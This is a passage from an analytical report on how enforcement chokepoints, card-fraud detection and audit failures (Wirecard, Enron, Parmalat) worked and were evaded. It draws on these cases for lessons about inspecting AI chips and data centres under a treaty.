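| Bank account for card payments | The few banks that take risky merchants | Days or weeks, and often the loss of money the old bank was holding |

A shop that takes cards needs an account at an acquiring bank, which collects the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa or Mastercard. Customers can dispute a charge months later, and if the shop has disappeared by then, the acquiring bank has to pay. Banks therefore investigate new merchants, and many refuse online pharmacies. Banks that accept them commonly hold back 10% of the revenue for 90 to 180 days as insurance, and a merchant that breaks the rules can lose all the money held back.

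Finding the bank, by contrast, took a single purchase. Levchenko and colleagues argued that defenders could update a blacklist of banks faster than spammers could open new accounts, which they called a rare asymmetry in the defenders' favour. They kept buying for four months after the main study. Several programmes changed banks, but only one bank appeared that the researchers had not already seen.

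### Cutting off the payments

Brand owners and card networks soon tried it. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011 and raised its fines for banks that served sellers of illegal goods. A brand owner who wanted to shut down a seller of counterfeits could now proceed as follows:

1. The brand owner buys something from the shop by card.
2. The card network traces the payment to the shop's bank.
3. The network tells the bank to deal with the merchant or face fines and, in the end, exclusion from the network.
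4. The bank closes the account.

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software. They placed 429 successful orders and obtained records of roughly 170 complaints. All but a handful of the accounts that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. Accounts also disappeared for other reasons, so readers can compare what the programmes did after losing an account with and without a complaint.

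| Next order after an account disappeared | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints against programmes selling drugs mainly forced them to change banks. These programmes were no more likely to stop selling than those whose accounts had closed for other reasons. But the forced move interrupted sales and in many cases probably cost the programme more than $1 million in held-back revenue. For programmes selling software, complaints seem to have doubled the chance that sales stopped, though this finding is based on only 16 accounts.

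Other evidence about the software sellers is stronger. In November 2011 a big software company complained about all the programmes and then about each new account they opened. A programme called OEMPay announced that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A poster on a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all the software programmes had closed, though two had survived by dropping the company's products, which left it no grounds to complain. The drug trade was bigger and richer, and nobody pursued it as relentlessly.

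The drug sellers also learned to spot the test purchases. Some telephoned new customers or asked for a scan of their driving licence. Others refused cards from banks that investigators had used. These precautions drove away real customers, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Sellers also lied to the banks about what they sold. In 2010 about 90% of the drug payments carried the correct code for the type of business, but by mid-2012 close to 70% carried a false one. A software seller ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. A few programmes tried PayPal or Bitcoin instead of cards, without success.

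Concentration alone does not make a good chokepoint. McColo hosted the controllers of most of the world's spam, but shutting it down gave defenders only four months of relief. The banks were a better target because they were slow to replace and a cheap test revealed which one a seller was using. Visa also had power over the banks through its contracts, which applied even in countries where Levchenko and colleagues doubted that selling these goods was illegal. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that cutting off payments could also limit services that knock websites offline for a fee.

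Advanced AI chips may be a similar chokepoint, but the comparison has to cover replacement time, tracing and leverage as well as the small number of suppliers. The software campaign also worked only because someone kept complaining about each new bank account. Where complaints were occasional, most sellers found another bank.

### Checking who sent a message

Email was not built to verify senders, so for decades anyone could put a bank's address on a message, much as anyone can write a false return address on an envelope. Three standards now address this:

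- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
- **DKIM** adds a cryptographic signature to each message. The receiving server checks it against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- **DMARC** ties these checks to the sender address that the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject or quarantine messages that fail.

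These authentication checks ignore the wording of a message, so better writing does not help a forger. But many honest senders hadn't set them up, so a provider that rejected all unauthenticated mail would have lost many real messages. Google began by requiring some form of authentication in 2022. The number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

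In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring much more of bulk senders, which for Gmail means anyone who sends it 5,000 or more messages a day. These senders must use all three standards, let people unsubscribe with one click and keep spam complaints below 0.3%, as EmailCloud's *Gmail and Yahoo Require Authentication for Bulk Senders* explains. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, the company slows down mail that breaks the rules and returns a code for the requirement that the sender failed. Spammers can read those codes too, but they learn only how to comply.

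Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages after the change, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. Valimail, which sells help with authentication, relays these figures in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. They don't show how much spam fell, because the count of unauthenticated messages drops when a florist sets up DKIM as well as when a forger gives up. A spammer can also buy a domain for a dollar and authenticate its mail. The provider can then hold that domain's bad behaviour against it, so the spammer has to keep buying new ones.

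### Other channels and AI-written messages

These defences don't protect people outside email. Levchenko and colleagues noted in 2011 that the same businesses advertised through blog comments, Twitter and search results. Scammers now also use text messages, social media and messaging apps, much as card fraud moved online when cards became harder to copy. Some of these channels take away the provider's best advantage, which is being able to read the messages. WhatsApp, for example, encrypts them, so a filter there has to rely mostly on who is sending, how often, and what users report. A scammer who talks a victim into a bank transfer or a cryptocurrency payment doesn't need a merchant account, so there is no acquiring bank to cut off.

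AI helps scammers most with the writing. Graham thought that filters would eventually reduce spam to a bland sentence and a link, which would sell very little. A language model can write persuasive messages that avoid the usual sales talk and differ from one another. Yet phishing emails' share of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated fell sharply between 2022 and 2025, as chatbots spread (see the previous section). This is some evidence that filters have coped with AI-written messages so far. However, Mandiant's figures cover break-ins at organisations rather than scams on private individuals, and email's share may have fallen simply because attackers found an easier method.

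The larger danger to filters is that AI could let scammers succeed with fewer messages. At the Storm campaign's sales rate, a spammer who stayed just below 5,000 messages a day, the threshold at which Gmail classes a sender as bulk, would wait almost seven years for one sale. If personal, well-researched messages fooled one reader in 10,000, the same spammer would find a victim every two days.

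## Payment card fraud and the move to unprotected channels

Card fraud is the use of someone else's payment card or card details without permission. The bank that issued the card has about a second to decide whether to approve a payment. It soon learns about many of its mistakes, because customers read their statements and report payments they didn't make. Company accounting fraud lacks this check, since the people who keep the records are often the ones who commit it. Banks also count their losses by type of fraud, so card fraud offers unusually good evidence on how fraud moves to unmonitored channels.

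### How a bank scores a payment

A typical system works in four steps:

1. The bank keeps a longitudinal profile of each cardholder, a record of that person's own past payments. It covers the usual amounts, shops, countries, hours and devices.
2. When a payment request arrives, software compares it with the profile. It also checks facts about the shop, such as whether thieves have recently used other stolen cards there.
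3. A model turns these features into a probability of fraud. Engineers have trained it on past payments, which customers' complaints sorted into fraudulent and genuine.
4. The bank compares the probability with a threshold, then approves the payment, declines it or asks the customer for more proof.

Say someone buys a £900 camera online at 3 a.m. The model might give this payment a 0.2% chance of being fraud if the card belongs to a photographer who works nights, and 6% if it belongs to a pensioner who has never shopped online. A rule based on population averages would treat both payments alike. Anti-doping authorities also use individual baselines in the Athlete Biological Passport, which compares an athlete's blood results with that athlete's earlier ones.

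### Setting the threshold

Suppose that a missed fraud costs the bank £200. Wrongly declining a payment costs it £4, for the lost fee, the call to the helpline and the risk that the customer switches to another card. If the probability of fraud is *p*, approving the payment costs 200*p* on average and declining it costs 4(1 − *p*). The bank should therefore decline when

200*p* > 4(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 4/204, or about 2%.

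If 100 payments each have a 3% chance of being fraud, approving them all lets through an expected three frauds, at a cost of £600. Declining them all annoys 97 honest customers, at a cost of £388, so the bank should decline them even though 97% of the refusals are mistakes. At a 1% chance of fraud, approving them all costs £200 and declining them all costs £396, so the bank should approve them and accept one expected fraud.

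The threshold depends on the amount at stake. If a missed fraud costs only £20, the bank should decline the payment when the chance of fraud is above 4/24, or about 17%, so a small payment can look more suspicious before the bank declines it. In Britain, the average loss per card in frauds on remote purchases (those made online, by phone or by post) fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body. UK Finance attributes the fall to extra security checks, but thresholds like these would also push thieves to spend less per card.

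This method suits a business that can absorb its losses. No single stolen card can ruin a bank, so the bank can refund victims and aim for the lowest average cost. It also knows roughly what each kind of mistake costs. An inspectorate would find it much harder to estimate the harm from missing a data centre.

The formula includes only the costs that fall on whoever sets the threshold. In the United States, shops generally pay for remote card fraud unless the customer has passed an extra identity check. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports losses on Visa, Mastercard and Discover debit cards. Between 2011 and 2021, the banks' losses from remote fraud stayed at about 4 cents per $100 spent remotely, while the shops' losses rose from 10 cents to 13.4 cents. A bank that passes on most of the loss has less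 reason to decline suspicious payments.

### How much fraud gets through

British card fraud came to 5.7p per £100 spent in 2025, down from 8.4p in 2016. In the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), it was 3.1 cents per €100 in the first half of 2023, according to The Paypers. In the euro area, about 0.016% of card payments, or one in 6,000, were fraudulent in the first half of 2025, measured by number rather than value, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026).

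These averages combine shop and remote payments, which have very different fraud rates. The table shows 2023 rates from *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2026). The American row covers only debit cards, while the others include credit cards.

| Fraud per 100 dollars or euros spent, 2023 | In person | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| United States, big networks | 14.2 cents | more than 19.2 cents |
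| Australia | 1.0 cent | 19.2 cents |
| EEA | 0.7 cents | 10.3 cents |

UK Finance estimates that banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, or £1.68 billion in total. This detection rate is measured in money and leaves out any fraud that nobody noticed. It also comes without a false alarm rate, so it doesn't show how many genuine payments banks declined to achieve it. Some related evidence comes from bank transfers, where Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that tighter checks had made some payments more awkward but found little sign of serious wider harm to customers or businesses.

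### Chip cards

The magnetic stripe on a card always holds the same data, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a copied code won't work for the next one. UK Finance attributes a long fall in British counterfeit card fraud since 2008 to chips. Losses fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. Thieves now typically use counterfeit cards in countries that have not fully adopted chips. Hayashi reports that in many countries the rate of fraud on remote payments rose significantly right after the switch to chips in the 2000s.

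The United States switched to chip cards in 2015, and no such surge followed. On the big networks, remote debit fraud had already risen from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before chips could have pushed much fraud to remote payments. It rose by less than 2 cents from 2015 to 2017 and by slightly more than 2 cents from 2017 to 2019.

One possible reason is that chips did not protect American shops very well. Thieves could still copy the magnetic stripe and use the copy in person, and they could use stolen cards fairly easily because shops did not require a PIN. Visa reported a 70% fall in counterfeit cases between December 2015 and September 2017 as shops upgraded, according to SecurityWeek. But *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found that the counterfeit rate for debit cards on the big networks had not declined. Both findings may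 be right, because Visa counted cases on one network over less than two years, while Hayashi compared the value of fraud with spending over a longer period.

Hayashi's other explanation is that by 2015 online shopping was already big business in America, and banks and shops had built defences for it. Countries that adopted chips ten years earlier had left their online payments more exposed. Under either explanation, fraudsters switch channels when the new one is easier to exploit than the old one.

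### Strong customer authentication

EU rules then introduced strong customer authentication for online payments in 2020, with exemptions for some payments. Payers must prove who they are with at least two of three things: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). Where a shop and bank apply the check, a stolen card number is no longer enough to make a payment.

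The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (2025) found less fraud on card payments that had passed this check. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require the check. Such payments made up 30% of card fraud by value in 2024, according to PwC Legal. This comparison probably exaggerates the protection each check provides. Payments to distant shops may be riskier anyway, and displacement adds to the gap because thieves who know the rules will choose shops that don't have to follow them.

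In Britain, losses on remote purchases fell by 29% between 2018 and 2023, from £506.4 million to £360.5 million. The fall began before 2020, so authentication can't explain all of it. Criminals also got around authentication by tricking customers into revealing the one-time passcodes their banks had sent them. They can use these codes to make purchases or to load the victim's card onto another phone. By 2025, losses had risen again to £423.5 million, and the number of defrauded cards had reached a record 3.2 million. Fraud losses on EEA cards rose too, by 29% in 2024, to €1.33 billion.

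### Persuading customers to pay

In an authorised push payment scam, the criminal persuades the victim to send the money. The real customer logs in on their usual phone with the right password, so authentication doesn't help. The longitudinal profile of the customer's payments is also less useful. UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual. By the time the large ones follow, the victim has a history of paying the same criminal. Romance scams involved an average of 9.7 payments per case in 2025.

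The table gives British losses from both kinds of fraud, including unauthorised bank transfers and cheque fraud. The 2026 figures come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

| British losses, £ million | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud | 783.8 | 730.4 | 708.7 | 703.4 | 343.5 |
| Authorised scams | 420.7 | 583.2 | 459.7 | 576.4 | 316.0 |
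| Total | 1,204.6 | 1,313.6 | 1,168.4 | 1,279.8 | 659.5 |
| Scams' share of total | 35% | 44% | 39% | 45% | 48% |

Criminals also switched to a different kind of scam. In one type, the victim means to pay a real solicitor or builder but is given the criminal's account number instead. Banks can catch some of these scams by checking whether the account holder's name matches the name the customer entered. Together, these scams and those in which criminals impersonate banks, police or company bosses fell from over half of scam losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. In the other type, the victim means to pay the criminal, for a phone that never arrives or an investment that doesn't exist. A name check doesn't catch these scams because the names match. Losses from them rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

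Most of the deception happens where banks can't see it. Victims' reports suggest that 66% of scam cases in 2025 began online and 17% by phone or text. UK Finance uses these figures to argue that technology and telecoms companies should share the cost. Its members would benefit from that, but banks do have little view of the channels where most scams begin.

### Making banks pay for scams

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of domestic scams, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. This made a missed scam more expensive for banks, so under the threshold formula it made sense for them to stop suspicious payments more often. The PSR (2026) reports that banks had refunded 88% of covered losses by March 2026.

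Frontier Economics found that the annual value of scams sent through Britain's main instant-transfer system was about 21%, or £73 million, lower in the first year under the rules than in 2023. It fell most at the firms that previously had the highest fraud rates, which suggests that the rules contributed. But the rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group.

UK Finance found that scam losses rose by 19% in 2025. Both results can be right, because Frontier Economics dated each scam by when it happened and UK Finance by when the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment scams can take years to realise what has happened, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 came from scams that happened before the new rules. UK Finance also counts international payments and larger businesses, which the refund rules don't cover.

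Late reporting is a weaker explanation for the 25% year-on-year rise in cases in the first half of 2026, because about 69% of those cases were purchase scams, and people usually notice fairly soon that their parcel hasn't come. Some of the rise may come from scammers moving to payments that the refund rules don't cover. Which?, a consumer group, points to sharp increases in scams using two such payment types, international transfers and transfers within the same bank. In *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, Frontier Economics judges, based on the first year only, that the fall in scams probably outweighed both the cost to banks and any shift to other channels.

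### Did fraud move, or just grow?

Online fraud would have grown even if none had moved there from other channels, because people started shopping online more. The value of remote debit payments on America's big networks rose fivefold between 2011 and 2021, from $360 billion to $1.8 trillion. At a constant fraud rate, losses would also have risen fivefold. The rate rose only gradually, so most of the growth in American remote fraud came from the increase in remote payments.

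This objection is weaker elsewhere. In the countries where remote fraud surged after chips arrived, the fraud rate jumped, and a rate already allows for growth in spending. Growing internet use also cannot easily explain why one type of British scam shrank while another grew. This evidence does not prove that the same criminals switched methods, because card thieves may have given up while new gangs specialised in investment scams.

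Total British fraud losses were 6% higher in 2025 than in 2020, but prices rose by about a quarter over those years, so losses fell in real terms. The number of cases rose by a third. Criminals do not automatically make up elsewhere what they lose in one channel, since losses from unauthorised fraud and scams both fell between 2021 and 2023, by a combined £145 million. Over the whole period from 2020 to 2025, however, unauthorised fraud losses fell by £80 million while scam losses rose by £156 million, so criminals appear to have more than made up in scams what they lost in unauthorised fraud.

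In the EEA, total payment fraud rose from €3.4 billion in 2022 to €4.2 billion in 2024. The EBA describes the rate as stable at around 0.002% of all payments by value, but that figure is rounded so coarsely that the rate could have risen by a quarter without changing it. The burden also shifted toward customers, who bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, mostly because of scams. A bank that looked only at its own losses could therefore conclude that it was controlling fraud while its customers lost more.

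### AI used by fraudsters and banks

Frontier Economics thinks scams would have grown without the refund rules, partly because AI gives fraudsters better tools, but could not estimate by how much. IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* (2026) reports that British banks have warned about deepfakes, cloned voices and synthetic identities. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organisations filed over 220,000 cases with Britain's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for the first half of a year. Account takeovers and identity fraud drove the increase, but it is unclear how many of these cases involved AI.

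Cloned voices should be most useful to criminals who pretend to be a bank, the police or the victim's boss, but those scams shrank. In 2025, losses to fake bank staff and police were £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020, and losses to fake bosses were £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021. AI may have helped investment and romance scams more, because a chatbot can keep up many friendly conversations at once. But banks already found those scams harder to stop, so their growth is weak evidence of AI's effect.

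There is less evidence on how AI helps the banks. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, argue that software can spot a manipulated customer by how the person uses the banking app, even when every password is correct, but they give no detection or false alarm rates. UK Finance credits voice recognition with helping to reduce fraud in telephone banking, where losses fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. Part of the fall is because fewer people now bank by phone. Criminals could try to fool voice recognition with cloned voices, but there is no sign in these losses that they had succeeded on a large scale by the end of 2025.

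## Wirecard, Enron and the auditors who accepted declared assets

A listed company publishes accounts that state what it owns, owes and earns. An outside accounting firm, called the auditor, checks them and signs an opinion on whether they are accurate. Treaty inspectors at a declared data centre would have a similar job, since they would also be checking a statement by someone who may be lying. Auditors have some advantages that inspectors may never get, including a legal right to see the books and a new audit every year. Even so, they approved the accounts in several of the largest frauds on record.

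### How to confirm a bank balance

Cash should be the easiest asset to check, because a bank knows what is in an account and normally has no reason to lie about it. Auditors use third-party confirmation, which means getting the facts from someone outside the company. For a bank balance, it works like this:

1. The company authorises its bank to answer the auditor's questions.
2. The auditor looks up the bank's contact details independently and sends it a request.
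3. The bank replies directly to the auditor.
4. The auditor compares the reply with the accounts and investigates any difference.

International auditing standards require auditors to keep control of the whole exchange, because a company that carries the request or the reply can substitute a forgery. Forgery is common in fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collects cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the culprits had created fake paper documents in 39% of cases and fake electronic ones in 28%. Only 11% of cases involved no concealment.

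Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, got past this check with one forged letter. Someone at the company scanned Bank of America's logo onto a made-up letter and ran it through a fax machine to make it look authentic. The letter confirmed that a Parmalat subsidiary in the Cayman Islands held about €3.95 billion at the bank, and the subsidiary's auditor, Grant Thornton, accepted it. In December 2003 the bank announced that the account did not exist, and Parmalat collapsed within days.

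### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, based near Munich, processed card payments for shops and websites. In 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's biggest listed companies. It said that in countries where it had no licence, partner companies processed the payments and owed it a commission. Prosecutors say executives invented billions of euros in revenue this way. The executives booked most of it through three partners in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*.

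A company that invents revenue has to explain why the cash never arrives. Wirecard said that a trustee in Asia held the commissions in accounts on its behalf, as security for the partner business. The money therefore never had to appear in Wirecard's own bank accounts. By the end of 2019 the trustee accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's claimed assets.

Wirecard's auditor, EY, is one of the world's four largest accounting firms and had approved the company's accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for the 2016 to 2018 accounts, EY had not asked OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money, to confirm the balances. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself. Wirecard had picked the trustee, so his word added little to the company's, even though he appeared to be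 an independent third party. Asking OCBC directly could have exposed the fraud years earlier.

At the end of 2019 Wirecard changed trustees, and the money supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, under the control of a lawyer in Manila. EY pressed harder this time and asked Wirecard to transfer some of the money to Germany as a test, but the transfer never arrived. In June 2020 the head offices of both banks told EY that the documents confirming the balances were fakes. One bank said that one of its junior employees had apparently fabricated a certificate. A company may be able to bribe someone in a branch, so an auditor needs confirmation from bank staff whom the company can't choose.

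Wirecard announced on 18 June that EY could not confirm the €1.9 billion. The Philippine central bank said that none of it had entered the country's financial system, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week after its announcement. EY called the fraud elaborate and said that even a thorough audit may not uncover collusion between people at several institutions. That defence is reasonable for the 2019 audit, which EY refused to sign, but much weaker for the three years in which EY had not asked the bank whether it held the money.

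### The insider, the newspaper and KPMG

The Financial Times had published doubts about Wirecard's accounts since 2015, but it lacked internal documents. It got them from Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office. In 2018 finance staff there told him that colleagues were forging contracts to create revenue, and he started an internal investigation. Gill says senior managers took it over and forced him out. He kept copies of the files, and his mother contacted journalists. The newspaper began to publish the allegations in January 2019.

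In October 2019 the Financial Times published internal spreadsheets that listed the customers behind Wirecard's supposed business in Dubai. Reporters contacted the companies on the list, and many had never heard of the partner that was supposedly processing their payments. EY could also have tried this kind of third-party confirmation, but it required the list, which came from inside Wirecard.

Wirecard then hired KPMG, another of the four largest accounting firms, for a special audit meant to clear its name. KPMG would not accept the trustee's papers as proof. It reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner revenue from 2016 to 2018 or about €1 billion in the trustee accounts existed. The bank statements it needed were missing, and the former trustee would not cooperate.

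Days earlier, Wirecard had told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of falsified accounts. KPMG had indeed found no forgery, but it had not found the money either. Whether such a result counts against a company depends on who bears the burden of proof. Investors held it against Wirecard, and the shares fell by about a quarter in a day, but the company kept operating for another eight weeks. Treaty inspectors could easily end up in the same position if a state loses the records for 5,000 chips and points out that nobody has proved a violation. Unless the treaty puts the burden of proof on the state, the state could hide chips by losing their records.

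### The regulator and the critics

Short sellers profit when a share price falls, which gives them a reason to look for fraud and also a reason to invent it. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, worried mainly about the second. In February 2019, less than three weeks after the Financial Times published its first report from the Singapore files, BaFin banned new bets against Wirecard shares for two months, which it had never done for a single company. In April it filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two of the newspaper's journalists, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma, for suspected market manipulation.

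BaFin was entitled to suspect the short sellers, since manipulation does happen, but it could have investigated Wirecard's accounts as vigorously as their trades, and it didn't. It treated Wirecard as a technology company and directly supervised only its banking subsidiary. It referred the accounts to a small private body, which had made little progress by the time Wirecard collapsed. BaFin based its ban on short selling partly on a story about a planned attack on the company, which came from Wirecard's side and reached BaFin through Munich prosecutors.

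Many investors took the ban as a sign that the regulator had looked into the allegations and found them false. Chancellor Angela Merkel also spoke in favor of Wirecard's expansion plans on a visit to Beijing in September 2019, although she later said she had not known of serious irregularities at the time. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, three months after the company failed, and BaFin's president lost his job the following January.

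### Trial and penalties

Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been in custody since July 2020 and on trial in Munich since December 2022. After more than 300 days of hearings, the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026). In early December 2026, the prosecutors had not yet said what sentences they wanted. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that Braun intended to speak for an entire day before the verdict.

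Braun says that he is innocent, that the partner business was real, and that others, led by the sales executive Jan Marsalek, stole the proceeds without his knowledge. The judges rejected this in September 2026. The presiding judge said the court had found no sign of the business or the alleged theft, Ostfriesen-Zeitung reports. Oliver Bellenhaus, an insider who is also a defendant, has confirmed the main points of the indictment. If the court convicts, it may confiscate almost €39 million from Braun and just over €6 million from Bellenhaus. Marsalek fled in 2020 and was still missing in November 2026. About 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing back, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München*.

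*Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (Moechel, 2026) puts the damage at about €24 billion. That is roughly the company's peak stock market value, so the fraud itself had created much of the value that was lost.

In 2023 APAS, which oversees auditors in Germany, fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other companies of public interest. It also fined five individual auditors. The ban and the damage to EY's reputation were far more expensive than the firm's fine, which was about 0.03% of the missing €1.9 billion. Some big clients, including Commerzbank, had already decided to leave. The penalties were weaker as a deterrent because they came three years after the collapse and as many as seven years after the audits in question.

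### Enron and its auditor's fees

Unlike Wirecard's auditor, which accepted fake documents, Enron's auditor had seen many of the company's real ones. Enron was an energy company in Houston that went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the five largest accounting firms.

Enron kept debt out of its accounts with special-purpose entities, companies set up for a single purpose. Under the American rules of the time, it could leave such an entity off its balance sheet if an outside investor controlled the entity and supplied at least 3% of its capital. Suppose an entity raises $3 million from an outsider, borrows $97 million from a bank, and buys a power station from Enron for $100 million. Enron reports a sale and no debt. If Enron has also promised to repay the bank should the power station lose value, it has really borrowed $97 million, but a reader of its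 balance sheet can't tell.

Some of Enron's entities didn't even meet the 3% rule, because Enron had indirectly supplied part of the "outside" money. Enron's finance chief ran others and earned millions from them. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, it cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million and added $628 million to its debt at the end of 2000.

Enron also booked the expected profit from long contracts on the day it signed them. This method, called mark-to-market accounting, works well for goods like wheat, whose market price anyone can look up. Many of Enron's contracts had no market price, so its staff estimated their value with their own models. In 2000 Enron signed a 20-year agreement with the video chain Blockbuster to deliver films over the internet. It booked about $110 million in profit from the service, which never got beyond a small trial.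 A bank can't confirm a figure like that, so an auditor has to challenge the client's assumptions about the next 20 years, even though the client usually knows the business better.

Andersen was in a poor position to challenge Enron's accounts. In 2000 it earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. An investigation by Enron's board found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of the entities alone, so it was checking structures it had been paid to help with. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew about the risky accounting, but they noted that fees could reach $100 million a year and decided to keep it. Andersen soon removed an in-house accounting expert from Enron's affairs after the company complained about his objections.

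Andersen had a partial excuse. It told Congress that Enron had withheld a side agreement about one of the entities. Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing the client. But the partner in charge of the audit and the Houston office both had much more at stake in Enron than the firm did. The risk to an audit firm's reputation does little to restrain a partner whose career depends on one client.

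Andersen was not unusually lax either. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) cites two comparisons in which Andersen's clients were no more likely than other auditors' clients to have to correct their accounts. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron papers. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff. If Andersen was typical, the problem was how companies hire and pay auditors. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit and by creating a public body to inspect auditors, but companies still choose and pay their auditor.

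### Three separate failures

The three scandals combined different weaknesses, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

| Failure | Wirecard | Enron | Parmalat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence came through the audited party | Yes: trustee's papers and screenshots | Partly: Enron's own valuations, and a withheld side agreement | Yes: a forged bank letter |
| Auditor depended on the client | To the usual degree: the company paid, for about a decade | Heavily: $52 million in a year, over half of it for other work | Yes: Grant Thornton kept the offshore subsidiaries after a rotation rule cost it the main audit |
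| State protected the firm | Yes: trading ban and criminal complaint | No, though the regulator had not fully reviewed an annual report since the one for 1997 | No clear sign |

Direct confirmation would probably have caught Wirecard and Parmalat, even with an auditor who wanted to keep the client. It would have done little to expose Enron, where the dispute was about what the documents meant. Greater auditor independence would have helped most there. Neither remedy helps when a government takes the company's side, but a newspaper in another country could keep publishing, as happened with Wirecard despite BaFin's opposition.

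Under an AI treaty the third failure would be normal, because the state is the audited party. Its police and courts would side with whoever runs the hidden data centre. The inspected site would at least not pay the inspectors, although a state that funds much of the inspectorate's budget could have some of the influence that Enron had over its auditor. Inspectors could do the equivalent of confirming a balance directly with the bank, for example by getting chip delivery figures from the chipmaker before looking at the state's own count.

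### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales had earlier studied who brings fraud to light, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They collected 216 cases of alleged fraud at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, from 1996 to 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits and left out those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. For each case they worked out who had first revealed the problem. Where this was someone other than the company itself, the shares were:

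| Who exposed the fraud | Share |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Media | 13% |
| Regulators of particular industries | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (the stock-market regulator) | 7% |

Stock analysts, short sellers and others accounted for the rest. Auditors and the SEC, the two groups whose main job is to check or police company accounts, together exposed as many of these frauds as employees did.

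Employees usually paid a price for it. Of those whom the researchers could name, 82% said that they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Money seems to help. American law gives people who report fraud against the government a share of what it recovers, and this often applies in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds and 14% of the others. Health care may differ in other ways too, but the gap is large. (Insiders also exposed Russia's state doping programme, at a much higher personal risk.)

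ACFE's 2026 report finds an even bigger role for informants. It covers 2,402 fraud cases from 143 countries and territories, which ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the cases, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered around a quarter of all cases. Internal audits found 15%, and external audits, the kind that EY and Andersen carried out, found only about 2%.

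The 2010 paper's 10% is a better guide than ACFE's 2% to how well auditors detect frauds like Enron's. Only 6% of ACFE's cases involved false financial statements, while 90% involved staff stealing or misusing an employer's assets, with a median loss of $100,000. External auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and at a big company $100,000 is far too small to do that.

ACFE also found that fraud lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal way to report it and 17 months at those without one. Organisations that set up a hotline probably have better controls in general, so the hotline may not explain the whole difference. An inspectorate would still want one, and it would have to be hosted where the state couldn't read the messages.

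### The frauds nobody caught

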